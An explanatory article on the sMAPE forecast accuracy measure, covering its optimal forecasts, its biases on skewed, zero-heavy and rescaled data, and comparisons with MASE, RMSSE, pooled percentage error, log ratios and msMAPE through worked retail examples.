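Because sMAPE penalizes low forecasts more than high ones, a forecaster might be able to lower the expected sMAPE by aiming high, depending on the distribution.

Suppose the forecaster raises the forecast $x$ by a small amount. For an outcome $y$ below $x$, the penalty goes up, and for an outcome above $x$, it goes down. Differentiating the sMAPE term gives the same rate of change on both sides, apart from the sign:

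$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\,\frac{2\,|y-x|}{y+x} = \begin{cases} +\dfrac{4y}{(x+y)^2} & \text{if } y < x,\\[2ex] -\dfrac{4y}{(x+y)^2} & \text{if } y > x. \end{cases}$$

The best forecast is where the expected gains and losses balance:

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{Y}{(x+Y)^2}\,;\;Y<x\right] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{Y}{(x+Y)^2}\,;\;Y>x\right].$$

The fractions make this the condition for a weighted median, in which an outcome $y$ has weight $y/(x+y)^2$. The weight is greatest for an outcome equal to the forecast. An outcome of twice or half the forecast has 89% of that maximum, an outcome ten times larger or smaller has 33%, and one a hundred times larger or smaller has 4%. Under MAPE the weight is $1/y$ instead, so the smallest outcomes always count most.

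Because sMAPE's weights contain the forecast, you can't find the best forecast by reweighting the distribution once, as you can for the (−1)-median. Gneiting gives a general formula for squared errors whose weights depend only on the outcome, and says that weights involving the forecast must be handled case by case. For sMAPE, that usually means a numerical search.

If the logarithm of the outcome has a symmetric distribution with a single peak, the best forecast under sMAPE is the ordinary median, so no search is needed. The log-normal distribution, a common model for sales and incomes, meets this condition. On the log scale, the sMAPE penalty depends only on the distance between forecast and outcome, and grows with it. The centre of a symmetric, single-peaked distribution minimises the expected value of any such penalty.

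Near that case, the best forecast under sMAPE stays close to the median. For the kettles, it is 500 to the nearest kettle, compared with 495 under MAPE. For the fans, it is again the median, 500, which has an expected sMAPE of 43.0%, compared with 47.0% for 400 and 46.4% for 600. For the skewed density $y\,e^{-y}$, the best forecast under sMAPE is about 1.74, slightly above the median, while the best under MAPE is only about a third of the mean.

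So sMAPE avoids most of MAPE's pull towards low forecasts, but it doesn't reward forecasting the mean. On skewed data, the forecast it rewards can be far from the mean. Suppose sales follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 500 and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the log scale, which gives a mean of 689. A forecaster aiming for a good sMAPE would report 500, and a budget that added up such forecasts would be 27% short.

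When the distribution has two peaks, the best forecast can also be far from the median. Suppose the shop sells toasters to the public and to a hotel chain, and sells 10 in four months out of ten, 60 in two and 100 in the other four. The mean is 56, the median is 60 and the MAPE target is 10.

| Toaster forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected sMAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 | 94.0% |
| 60 | 36 | 77.1% |
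| 100 | 44 | 75.5% |

A forecaster who wants the lowest sMAPE would report 100 every month, 79% more than the shop sells on average. Months with sales of 10 are so far from a forecast of 100 that they get only a third of the full weight, so the forecaster mostly ignores them. The balance condition alone doesn't identify this answer. A small move in either direction from 60 or from 100 makes the score worse, so the forecaster has to compare the expected scores of both. Software that starts its search near 60 and moves downhill would stop at 60.

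### Rolling a die

The distribution behind a real series is rarely known, so it is hard to separate a forecaster's skill from the effect of the score. A fair die removes that problem because its distribution is known. Kolassa and Martin (2011) used one in *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)* to warn practitioners against choosing a forecasting method by its MAPE. The player forecasts the same number for every roll of a six-sided die and averages the penalties over many rolls. All six numbers are equally likely and nobody can know more than that about the next roll, so the player's only choice is which number to report.

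| Forecast | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | MAPE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.17 | 1.83 | 52% | 59.8% |
| 3 | 3.17 | 1.50 | 61% | 47.5% |
| 3.5 | 2.92 | 1.50 | 71% | 47.1% |
| 4 | 3.17 | 1.50 | 81% | 46.2% |
| 5 | 5.17 | 1.83 | 110% | 51.6% |

The best forecast under squared error is the mean, 3.5. Absolute error is the same for every forecast from 3 to 4. The best forecast is 2 under MAPE and 4 under sMAPE.

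The weights explain why a forecast of 4 has a better expected sMAPE than a forecast of 3, although three faces lie below 3.5 and three above. Outcomes further from the forecast in ratio have less weight. At a forecast of 3, the low rolls can be further away than the high ones, because a 1 is a third of the forecast while a 6 is only double it. The rolls of 4, 5 and 6 together therefore slightly outweigh the rolls of 1, 2 and 3, so moving up improves the expected score. At a forecast of 4, a roll of 1 has 64% of the weight of a roll of 4, and a roll of 6 has 96%. The rolls of 5 and 6 together weigh less than the rolls of 1 to 4, so moving up again would worsen the expected score.

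The differences in sMAPE are small. A player who forecasts 3.5 for each roll scores less than one percentage point worse than one who forecasts 4. But the bias adds up when the forecasts are summed. Over 100 rolls the expected sum is 350, while the best single-roll forecasts under sMAPE sum to 400, which is 14% too high, and those under MAPE sum to 200, which is 43% too low.

The best forecast under sMAPE is also always a possible outcome, in this case a face of the die. On the log scale, the sMAPE curve bends downwards on each side of the outcome because tanh levels off. The expected penalty is an average of these curves, so between two neighbouring possible outcomes it also bends downwards and is lowest at one of the two ends. When the outcomes are whole numbers, so is the best forecast. Someone who tuned forecasts to sMAPE would never forecast 2.5 for a product that sells 2.5 units a month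 on average.

### The case against sMAPE

The rule about whole numbers is one of the complaints in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* (Kolassa, 2026). The paper also objects that when the outcome is zero, every forecast above zero gets the same penalty, and that for products with enough months of no sales, the best forecast under sMAPE is zero, which is typically useless. These problems weaken a common reason for adopting sMAPE, which is that MAPE breaks down on slow-moving products. Kolassa concludes that sMAPE is "either unnecessary or dangerous" and that nobody should use it.

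sMAPE is unnecessary on the data where it behaves well. If log sales have a symmetric distribution with one peak, the best forecast under sMAPE is the median, which is also the best forecast under mean absolute error, a simpler formula. Svetunkov, who also advises against sMAPE, says that on such data a model fitted by minimising absolute error typically estimates the median more precisely than one fitted by minimising sMAPE. This makes sense because sMAPE gives less weight to outcomes far from the forecast, which also carry information about where the median lies.

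This argument is complete for a single series. To average absolute errors across several series, the evaluator first has to put them on a common scale. Dividing each series' errors by the naive forecast's error on that series does this without adding weights that depend on the forecast being scored.

How dangerous sMAPE is depends on how people use it. If ten competent models forecast the sales of large supermarkets and all are within 10% of the truth, sMAPE, MAPE and the log error will probably rank them in much the same order. The danger is much greater when someone trains or tunes a model on sMAPE, because the model will then produce forecasts like the 100 toasters and the 4s on the die.

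### What its defenders can say

In *How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*, Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen give a reason for dividing by the average of the outcome and the forecast rather than, for example, the larger of the two, a question the competitions left open. They treat both numbers as imperfect estimates of some true value $v$. An estimate has relative accuracy $\varepsilon$ if it lies between $v(1-\varepsilon)$ and $v(1+\varepsilon)$. The distance between the outcome and the forecast is then the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which both can be estimates of the same $v$ with relative accuracy $\varepsilon$.

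Suppose $x$ is the smaller of the two. The true value can't be more than $x/(1-\varepsilon)$, or $x$ would be too far below it, and it can't be less than $y/(1+\varepsilon)$, or $y$ would be too far above it. Some $v$ satisfies both limits as long as $y(1-\varepsilon) \le x(1+\varepsilon)$, which rearranges to

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{y-x}{x+y}.$$

The smallest such $\varepsilon$ is half the sMAPE term. For an outcome of 100 and a forecast of 150, $\varepsilon$ is 20% and the value in between is 125, since 100 is 20% below 125 and 150 is 20% above it.

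The derivation is correct, and it gives a good reason to use the formula when the measurements are about as unreliable as the forecasts, as might be the case for river flow or the size of an animal population. That reason doesn't apply to the kettles, because the shop knows it sold 520 in July and the buyer doesn't want a compromise between sales and the forecast.

Kreinovich and colleagues also use sMAPE to explain why forecasters sometimes do well to combine two forecasts by their geometric mean, but they mistake a maximum for a minimum. They look for the number with the smallest total sMAPE against two given values, set the derivative to zero and get the geometric mean. For the values 100 and 400, the geometric mean is 200, and its average sMAPE against the two is 66.7%, the highest of any number between them. Either 100 or 400 would score 60%. The cause is the same downward bend that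 produces whole-number forecasts for the die.

The 200% limit is useful when some forecasts diverge. NeuroBench, a benchmark for brain-inspired computing, uses sMAPE to score a task in which models predict a chaotic series. Some predictions run off to infinity, and just one of them would make the average of an unbounded score infinite. With sMAPE, the average over many runs stays finite. But a run that diverges completely scores only 8 points worse than one whose forecasts are fifty times the true values. The organisers could also have capped a different score, or reported the number of failed runs separately, which would tell readers more.

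In their working paper *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, Makridakis and Hibon compare the main measures on two statistical criteria and two that concern users. They conclude that no measure is best on all four, and prefer sMAPE and mean squared error for reporting a method's results. Users like a score without units, and a manager can make sense of "4% off" without knowing the size of the shop. But MAPE has the same advantage and is easier to explain, so preferring sMAPE to MAPE needs another reason, such as its upper limit or its milder pull towards low forecasts.

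The remaining argument for sMAPE is continuity with earlier results. Petropoulos and Makridakis use it to compare progress across competitions. A simple method called Theta beat a naive benchmark by 2.46% in M3, while the winner of M4 beat a combination of simple methods by 9.4%. Changing the measure would have made these figures harder to compare. However, their comparison already mixes measures, since it begins with a 1979 study that used MAPE. Hyndman also points out that the M3 forecasts are public, so anyone can score them again with another measure. He sees little reason to use sMAPE except for convenience when comparing a new method with the published M3 results, which he could not reproduce. Someone who needs that comparison can report sMAPE for it and rank the models on another score.

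## Check for zeros, negative values and differences of scale

The ratio rule for sMAPE holds only when the outcome and the forecast are both positive. Real data often break that condition, and the software may give no warning. Darts, a Python forecasting library, raises an error when computing the MAPE of a series that contains a zero, but it returns an sMAPE for the same series. Evaluators therefore need to check the data before trusting the score.

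### Zeros and wrong signs

If the shop sells nothing and the forecast $x$ is any number other than zero, the sMAPE term is

$$\frac{2\,|0-x|}{|0|+|x|} = 2 = 200\%.$$

When a shop sells no kettles, sMAPE gives a forecast of 1 and a forecast of 1,000 the same score, 200%. *Error measures* objects that a firm that plans production from its forecasts will care a lot whether it expected 100 or 1,000 units when nobody bought any. A forecast of zero also scores 200%, whether the shop sold one kettle or 500.

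Negative numbers cause a similar problem. When the outcome and the forecast have opposite signs, $|y-x|$ equals $|y|+|x|$, so the term is again 200%, regardless of the size of the error. Svetunkov's examples are a forecast of 0.1 for an outcome of −0.1 and a forecast of 1,000 for an outcome of −0.001.

A single zero can dominate an average sMAPE score. The code for Hugging Face's sMAPE metric (2022) includes an example with outcomes of 3, −0.5, 2 and 7 and forecasts of 2.5, 0, 2 and 8. The score is 0.579 on a scale from 0 to 2. The first two forecasts both miss by 0.5, but the first adds 0.18 to the sum being averaged, while the second adds 2, or 86% of that sum.

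Armstrong's original formula can give negative scores, so in code that uses it, one bad forecast can cancel out others. For example, an outcome of −3 and a forecast of 1 give a score of −400%, which offsets two forecasts that scored 200% each.

### Differenced and centred data

Forecasters often difference a series, replacing each value with its change from the previous one. Suppose the kettle forecaster issued the same four forecasts one month at a time, knowing the previous month's sales. The shop could score either the sales or the monthly changes, and each forecast would miss by the same number of kettles either way.

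| Month | Actual change | Forecast change | Miss | sMAPE on sales | sMAPE on changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | +45 | +25 | 20 | 3.9% | 57% |
| August | −50 | −40 | 10 | 2.1% | 22% |
| September | +90 | +60 | 30 | 5.5% | 40% |
| October | −20 | 0 | 20 | 3.6% | 200% |
| Average | | | 20 | 3.8% | 80% |

The October forecast was for no change, so sMAPE gives it the maximum penalty for a miss of 20 kettles. The naive forecast predicts no change every month, so on differenced data it scores 200% whenever sales change. A forecaster who predicted a rise of 1,000 kettles every month would get a better score, 187%.

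Centring a series by subtracting its average is just as harmful. If the shop subtracts 500 from everything, the July forecast of 500 kettles becomes 0 and scores 200% unless sales are exactly 500. If sales follow a bell curve around 500, any other forecast, even 900 kettles, has a better expected score, because some outcomes fall on the same side of the average as the forecast.

An evaluator can compute sMAPE on centred data by accident. Hewamalage and colleagues note that most machine-learning models, apart from those based on decision trees, train better on normalised data, and normalising usually includes subtracting an average. The evaluator has to convert the forecasts back to the original units, here kettles, before scoring them. According to its documentation, PyTorch Forecasting's sMAPE assumes outcomes of zero or more.

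### A zero forecast of a zero outcome

If the actual value and the forecast are both zero, the sMAPE formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The forecast was perfect, so a score of 0% seems natural, and Darts and permetrics use that rule. According to R Documentation's *Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, the Metrics package for R returns "not a number" for such a pair, which makes any ordinary average that includes it "not a number" too. The R package tspredit leaves the pair out of the average (RDocumentation's *sMAPE.ts*). A small Python library, autopycoin, lets users choose between adding a constant to a zero denominator and skipping the pair.

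These rules can determine which forecaster scores better. Suppose the shop stocks an expensive espresso machine and, over ten days, sells 0 on five days and 1, 2, 2, 2 and 4 on the others. One forecaster always predicts 0 and another always predicts 2.

| Rule when both numbers are zero | Always 0 | Always 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Count the pair as 0% | 100% | 113% |
| Skip the pair | 200% | 113% |
| Leave it undefined | no score | 113% |
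| Use a larger denominator for every pair | 95% | 108% |

The forecaster who always predicts 2 never has a pair in which both values are zero, and gets 113% under the first three rules. The one who always predicts 0 beats that score under the first rule and does much worse under the second. Skipping these pairs averages the forecasters' errors over different days and gives no credit for correctly predicting the five days without sales. Anyone who skips pairs should at least skip the same dates for every forecaster. *How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact* (Kolassa, 2023) makes a similar point about MAPE, where the handling of zeros affects both the score and the forecast that minimises it.

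The last row of the table uses a modified sMAPE, often called msMAPE, with the denominator

$$\max(|y|+|x|+\epsilon,\; 0.5+\epsilon), \qquad \epsilon = 0.1.$$

The denominator never falls below 0.6, so tiny values no longer produce huge percentages. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) found sMAPE unstable because both of its datasets contained values close to zero, so it changed the denominator using a constant of 0.1. Values close to zero are the usual reason for this kind of change.

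The 0.1 in msMAPE is a fixed number, so the score depends on the units of the data. If the shop sells 200 units against a forecast of 100, msMAPE is 67%, the same as sMAPE. If the shop records sales in thousands, the same pair becomes 0.2 and 0.1, and msMAPE is 33%. Hewamalage and colleagues object that one threshold can't suit both a series that reaches 1,000 and a series that stays between 0 and 1. They also say that researchers often disapprove of msMAPE because nobody has worked out its statistical properties. The name alone doesn't identify the formula, either. Hewamalage and colleagues credit it to Suilin in 2017, while *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error for time series* (Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi, 2017) credits the 2004 working paper by Chen and Yang. A paper that reports msMAPE needs to print the formula and the units.

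Very small constants don't cause this problem. TorchMetrics, a library of scores for neural networks, sets a small minimum for the denominator (Lightning AI's *Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error (SMAPE)*), and Hugging Face uses the smallest rounding step of the computer's arithmetic. In practice, both give a zero forecast of a zero outcome a score of 0% and don't affect scores in ordinary cases.

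When the actual value is zero, sMAPE gives the maximum penalty to any nonzero forecast, however close. A neural network seldom outputs exactly zero. If it predicts 0.001 espresso machines on a day without sales, its sMAPE for that day is 200%. Rounding the forecast to 0 reduces this to 0%, if 0/0 is counted as 0. Comparing a network with a method that produces exact zeros therefore partly measures whether the forecasts were rounded.

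### Series with many zeros

Under the usual rule that a correct forecast of zero scores 0%, the best forecast by sMAPE for a product that often doesn't sell is zero. To find when this happens, let $p$ be the share of periods with no sales, and suppose the forecaster can't tell in advance which periods those will be. Let $e$ be the lowest average sMAPE, on the scale from 0 to 2, that a single forecast can reach on the periods with sales.

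Always forecasting zero costs nothing in the empty periods and 2 in the others, which averages $2(1-p)$. The best non-zero forecast costs 2 in every empty period and $e$ on average in the others, so it averages $2p + (1-p)e$. Zero wins when

$$2(1-p) < 2p + (1-p)\,e, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{2-e}{4-e}.$$

| Average error on periods with sales, $e$ | Share of zeros above which zero wins |
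|---|---|
| 0 (the size of every sale is known) | 50% |
| 0.4 | 44% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% |

Once more than half of the periods have no sales, even a forecaster who knows the size of each sale, but not its timing, can't beat a constant forecast of zero under absolute error or sMAPE. The best forecast under absolute error is the median, which becomes zero when half of the outcomes are zero. Under sMAPE, zero becomes the best forecast at a smaller share of empty periods, and the less predictable the sale sizes are, the smaller that share is.

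If a product's sales are randomly timed (a Poisson distribution) and average 0.75 a day, it sells nothing on 47% of days. Absolute error favours a forecast of 1, but sMAPE favours a forecast of 0, which scores 105.5% compared with 107.5% for 1. A shop that picked its method by sMAPE would plan for no sales of a product that sells about 274 units a year.

Changing how sMAPE handles pairs where the forecast and the actual value are both zero doesn't fix it. Scoring those pairs as 0% can favor a constant forecast of zero, which would leave a shop with no stock. If the software skips them instead, a constant forecast of zero always scores 200%, the worst possible score, and the best constant forecast becomes the typical size of a sale. For a product that sells 2 units on one day in ten, that is a forecast of 2 a day, ten times the average demand of 0.2, which would lead to overstocking.

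Lokad, a company that makes inventory software, compares a flat forecast of zero with a flat forecast of one third of a unit a day, the product's average. The absolute error is 0.33 for zero and 0.44 for the average. If the product sells one unit every third day, the gap is wider with sMAPE, which is 67% for zero and 167% for the average. But a forecast of zero will probably lead to a reorder point (the stock level at which the shop orders more) of zero, so the shop will keep running out.

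Other error measures have the same problem. *Accuracy of intermittent demand forecasting systems in the enterprise* tested five forecasting systems on about 16,000 real products. It warns that the usual statistical error measures, such as MASE, favour forecasts that are too low and sometimes zero, and contrasts these measures with ones based on inventory.

A bad choice of forecast can also go unnoticed, because once the shop stops ordering the product, it records no sales and the zero forecast scores a perfect 0% every day. The evaluator should therefore separate zeros caused by a lack of demand from those caused by an empty shelf or a broken till, and leave the latter out of the comparison. Scoring longer periods may also help. If the shop orders weekly, weekly totals matter more than daily ones, and the product that sells 0.75 units a day has a week without sales less than 1% of the time.

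### Where the scale starts

Multiplying the forecasts and actual values by the same constant doesn't change sMAPE, because the constant cancels. The kettle forecaster scores 3.8% whether the shop counts in kettles, dozens or revenue at a fixed price. Adding a constant does change the score, because it changes the denominator but not the error. For example, the same temperature forecasts can score differently in Celsius and Kelvin because the two scales have different zero points.

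| Forecast and outcome | Celsius | Fahrenheit | Kelvin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 °C forecast, 20 °C observed | 9.5% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 °C forecast, −1 °C observed | 200% | 11.3% | 0.7% |

All six scores are for a miss of two degrees Celsius. Hewamalage and colleagues state that percentage errors only make sense if the data have a meaningful zero. Celsius temperatures, unlike counts of kettles, don't have one, because 0 °C doesn't mean no temperature.

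The choice of temperature scale can reverse a ranking by sMAPE. Suppose a winter day reaches 2 °C and a summer day reaches 30 °C. Forecaster A predicts 3 and 31, and forecaster B predicts 2 and 34. In Celsius, A's average sMAPE is 21.6% and B's is 6.3%, so B ranks first. In kelvin, A's is 0.35% and B's is 0.66%, so A ranks first. Kelvin has the advantage of a true zero, but it gives every weather forecast a score below a few per cent, so readers may think all of them are excellent. Errors in degrees avoid the problem because they are the same on both scales.

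Taking logarithms also moves the zero point. July's kettle forecast scores 3.9% on the original figures, but 0.6% if the evaluator takes natural logarithms of the forecast and sales, and 1.0% if the shop counts in dozens before taking logarithms.

A percentage error can also be low because the series stays far from zero compared with how much it moves. Chen and colleagues mention a model of stock prices by Esfahanipour and Aghamiri with a percentage error of 1.3%. The price moved by about 1.2% on an average day, so repeating yesterday's price would have done about as well.

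### Series of different sizes

sMAPE has no unit, so an evaluator can average it over products that sell in very different quantities, giving each product the same weight. Suppose one product sells 1 unit and another sells 1,000. Forecaster A predicts the small product perfectly and says 900 for the large one, which scores 10.5%. Forecaster B predicts the large product perfectly and says 2 for the small one, which scores 67%. A averages 5.3% and B averages 33.3%, although A is wrong by 100 units and B by one.

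The example in the TorchMetrics documentation has the same pattern. Its outcomes are 1, 10 and 1,000,000, and its forecasts are 0.9, 15 and 1,200,000. The miss of 5 units scores 40%, and the miss of 200,000 units scores 18%.

Slow sellers are also harder to predict in percentage terms, however good the forecaster is. If sales follow a Poisson distribution and the forecaster knows the true average, the expected sMAPE is about 2.5% for a product that sells 1,000 a day and about 94% for a product that sells 1 a day. The average of the two is about 48%, nearly all of which comes from random variation in sales of the slow product. A better model that cut the fast product's error by a fifth would lower the average by only a quarter of a percentage point. Blue Yonder's *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE) Has Served Its Duty and Should Now Retire* criticizes MAPE on similar grounds, using the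 example of a forecast of 1.9 cans of tuna when one was sold. The error is an "alarming" 90%, but it amounts to less than one can.

Equal weights can still be what the evaluator wants. A missing spare part may stop a customer's machine even if the part sells only once a month, and *Error measures* acknowledges that a slow-selling product may matter as much as a fast-selling one, or more. Someone testing a general-purpose model may also want every series to count equally. The evaluator should choose the weights deliberately, because using plain absolute error is also a weighting choice that lets the biggest sellers dominate the score.

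The same weighting applies within a single seasonal series. If the shop sells 10 fans in January and the forecast was 20, the score is 67%. If it sells 500 in July and the forecast was 400, the score is 22%. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that percentage errors understate missed peaks and exaggerate noise in quiet periods, which makes them a poor way to judge forecasts of electricity demand, where the peaks matter most.

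### Checks to run before scoring

An evaluator can run these checks on the data in a few minutes. The right-hand column is for readers who have only the scores.

| Check in the data | Warning sign in the results |
|---|---|
| Share of zeros in each series, especially above about a third | A flat zero forecast ranks near the top, and many single scores equal exactly 200% |
| Zeros caused by empty shelves or missing records | Scores improve in the weeks when the product was out of stock |
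| Pairs where forecast and outcome are both zero, and the software's rule for them | Two libraries disagree about the same forecasts, or forecasters have different numbers of cases |
| Negative values, including those created by differencing or centring | Tiny misses score 200%, and the naive forecast scores 200% throughout |
| Whether zero means "none" | Converting the units changes the score or the ranking |
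| Typical size of each series | The average is far above the median series, or the winner changes without the slowest sellers |

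## Other scores for point forecasts

A shop whose data fail those checks can choose among several replacements for sMAPE, but these can rank the same forecasts differently. Suppose the shop sells hundreds of kettles and about ten stand mixers a month, and in most months sells no espresso machines. Two forecasters each predict sales from July to October.

| Product | Sales, February to June | Sales, July to October | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
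|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettles | 475, 525, 475, 425, 475 | 520, 470, 560, 540 | 500, 480, 530, 560 | 560, 430, 520, 580 |
| Stand mixers | 10, 14, 10, 6, 10 | 10, 8, 12, 10 | 13, 11, 15, 13 | 11, 9, 11, 9 |
| Espresso machines | 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

On kettles, A misses by 20 on average and B by 40. On mixers, A misses by 3 every month and B by 1. For the espresso machine, A always forecasts zero and B forecasts one a month, which is the average for the four months.

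### Errors scaled by the naive forecast

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the forecaster's mean absolute error by the average error the naive forecast would have made in the past. For a history of $T$ values and a horizon of $H$,

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}|y_{T+h}-x_{T+h}|}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-1}|}.$$

Kettle sales changed by 50 every month from February to June, so A's average miss of 20 gives a MASE of 20/50, or 0.40. For seasonal data, the denominator is usually the average absolute difference between each value and the one a season earlier. The evaluator computes MASE for each series and then averages the results.

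*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) proposed MASE after testing the existing measures on three ordinary series: an M3 competition series with repeated values, monthly returns on Walt Disney shares, and sales of a lubricant in large containers. Only MASE gave a usable number for all three. It can handle zeros and negative values because its denominator is based on changes in the series rather than its levels.

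The denominator depends only on the history, so it doesn't affect which forecast is best for a series. That is the median, as with plain absolute error, and for a product that sells in fewer than half of the months the median is zero. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) uses squares to avoid this:

$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{(y_{T+h}-x_{T+h})^2}{D}},$$

where $D$ is the average squared change from one value to the next in the history.

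RMSSE favours the mean, at least when the horizon is long. When each series has only one month to forecast, the square root cancels the square and leaves an absolute error, so the best forecast is the median. An evaluator with a short horizon should leave out the root. RMSSE is also more sensitive than MASE to a single very large error.

*Foundation or Formula?* shows that the choice between MASE and RMSSE can change which point forecast scores better. In its simulated demand series, about 70% of the values are zero. TimesFM-3's usual point forecast, the median, had a MASE of 0.68 to 0.78 and an RMSSE of 0.77 to 0.81, depending on the length of the series. Using the average of the model's nine quantiles instead raised MASE to between 0.92 and 1.00 and lowered RMSSE to between 0.69 and 0.76, although both forecasts came from the same predictive distribution. A flat forecast of zero had a lower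 MASE than either. *On Forecast Stability* avoids this problem by using MASE for the M3 and M4 monthly data and RMSSE for two sets of retail sales.

### Pooled percentage errors and log ratios

The pooled percentage error adds up all the misses before dividing:

$$\text{pooled error} = \frac{\sum_i |y_i-x_i|}{\sum_i |y_i|}.$$

The total absolute error divided by the total of the actual values is often called WAPE in software, for weighted absolute percentage error. It is defined even if some months have no sales, as long as something sold in another month. The denominator is the same for every forecaster, so WAPE gives the same ranking as total absolute error and, like it, favours forecasting the median of each series. The biggest sellers have the most influence on the result. The totals only make sense if all series use the same unit, which rules out combining kettles with litres of paint.

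A pooled error is also hard to judge without knowing how fast the products sell. Tichy makes this point in an article about forecasts that Blue Yonder supplied to the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's, where sales volume was the main factor explaining the accuracy figures. If sales follow a Poisson distribution with a known average, the expected pooled error is 74% for a product that sells 1 a day, 25% for one that sells 10 and 8% for one that sells 100.

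The absolute log ratio, $|\ln x - \ln y|$, measures how many times too high or too low a forecast is. It is close to sMAPE for small misses but doesn't level off for large ones. Taking logarithms keeps outcomes in the same order, so the best forecast is again the median. An average of 0.15 means forecasts are typically off by a factor of $e^{0.15}$, or about 1.16. The score is undefined for zeros and negative values because they have no logarithm.

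### A patched sMAPE

Another option is msMAPE, the version of sMAPE whose denominator never falls below 0.6. Smyl (2025), in *Sparse-Proof sMAPE*, proposed a measure with the same abbreviation for series with large values or many zeros, as long as forecasts and outcomes are never negative. Kolassa (2025), in *Know Your Errors!*, responded by calling for simulation to learn how any error measure behaves in different situations.

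Even with the 0.6 minimum, msMAPE can favour a useless forecast, which was Kolassa's objection to sMAPE. For the product with Poisson sales that average 0.75 a day, the expected msMAPE is 97.6% for a constant forecast of 0 and 98.6% for a constant forecast of 1. Both scores are a little lower than under sMAPE, but the zero forecast still scores better. As with sMAPE, the forecast that minimises msMAPE is not a standard quantity such as the mean or median, and finding it usually takes a numerical search.

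### Five scores, two winners

Here are the scores for the shop's three products. Each cell gives A's score and then B's.

| Score | Kettles | Mixers | Espresso machines | All products | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASE | 0.40 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.50 / 0.75 | 0.55 / 0.60 | A |
| RMSSE | 0.42 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.63 / 0.55 | B |
| Pooled error | 3.8% / 7.7% | 30% / 10% | 100% / 150% | 4.5% / 8.0% | A |
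| Log ratio | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.27 / 0.10 | undefined | 0.15 / 0.09 | B |
| msMAPE | 3.8% / 7.7% | 26% / 10% | 49% / 166% | 26% / 61% | A |

A's forecasts are better for the kettle and B's are better for the mixer under all five scores. The scores differ in how they treat the espresso machine and how much weight they give each product.

MASE and RMSSE disagree because of the espresso machine. A's absolute errors on it add up to 4 and B's to 6. A's squared errors add up to 16, all from one miss, while B's add up to 1 + 1 + 9 + 1 = 12. The gaps on the other two products hardly change, so this reversal is enough to give B the better RMSSE.

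Kettles make up 98% of the units sold, so they settle the pooled error. Without them, B would win by 23% to 36%.

The log ratio can't handle zeros, so it has to leave out the espresso machine. On the other two products, B scores better because its advantage on mixers outweighs A's on kettles. Some evaluators avoid zeros by adding 1 to every forecast and outcome. The espresso machine can then be included, and A scores better, with 0.23 against B's 0.31.

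Under msMAPE, B's forecast of one machine scores 182% in each month without sales, while A's forecast of zero scores 0%, and this difference outweighs all the others between their scores.

A buyer who loses about the same amount on each unit of forecast error has good reason to use the pooled error. If the shop needs average demand for the espresso machine to budget or plan stock, A's forecast is no use, whatever its MASE, and RMSSE would be the better metric.

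### Where MASE's denominator fails

Suppose mixer sales had been 10, 10, 10, 10 and 11 from February to June. The average monthly change would be 0.25, and the same mixer forecasts would give A a MASE of 12 and B a MASE of 4. Averaged over the three products, A would score 4.3 and B 1.85, so B would win even though no forecast or outcome had changed. If mixer sales had been exactly 10 every month, the denominator would be zero and neither forecaster would have a score.

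A short history makes the denominator unreliable even when sales vary. In one of the seasonal simulations in *Foundation or Formula?*, a history of 24 months left only 12 year-on-year differences to average. The denominator's standard deviation across simulated series was a third of its mean, compared with 9% with a history of 200 months.

Taking the arithmetic mean of the ratios can also unfairly favor the benchmark. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring Forecasting Accuracy*, give the example of a method with half the benchmark's error on one series and twice its error on another. The mean ratio is 1.25, which makes the benchmark look better, although each was better by a factor of two on one series. They recommend the geometric mean instead, which is 1 here.

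For the shop, A's mean absolute error divided by B's is 0.5 on kettles, 3 on mixers and 0.67 on the espresso machine. The ordinary average of these ratios is 1.39, which makes B look better. Dividing B's errors by A's instead gives an average of 1.28, which makes A look better. The geometric mean is exactly 1 in both directions, a tie. It also doesn't depend on the history, because any common denominator cancels out. However, one series with a perfect score makes the geometric mean zero. Davydenko and Fildes suggest replacing a zero error with a small number such as 0.001 and then trimming the extreme ratios.

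MASE scores for different horizons aren't comparable, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out. The denominator measures errors one step ahead, but forecasts usually get worse further out. If a series moves by purely random steps, the naive forecast is the best possible, yet its expected MASE over a 12-month horizon is about 2.4. A reader who thinks any score above 1 means "worse than naive" would reject this forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend computing the historical naive errors over the same horizon as the forecasts.

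Some papers scale by the test period instead of the history. *ModelRadar* (Cerqueira et al., 2025) prints a formula for MASE that uses the same observations in the numerator and denominator, although this may just be loose notation. For the shop, dividing by the average change between July and October gives A a score of 0.63 and B a score of 0.56, which again reverses the result. Misses also count for less if the test months are volatile, and a product that sells nothing in the test period has a denominator of zero. Anyone reporting MASE should therefore say which months went into the denominator.

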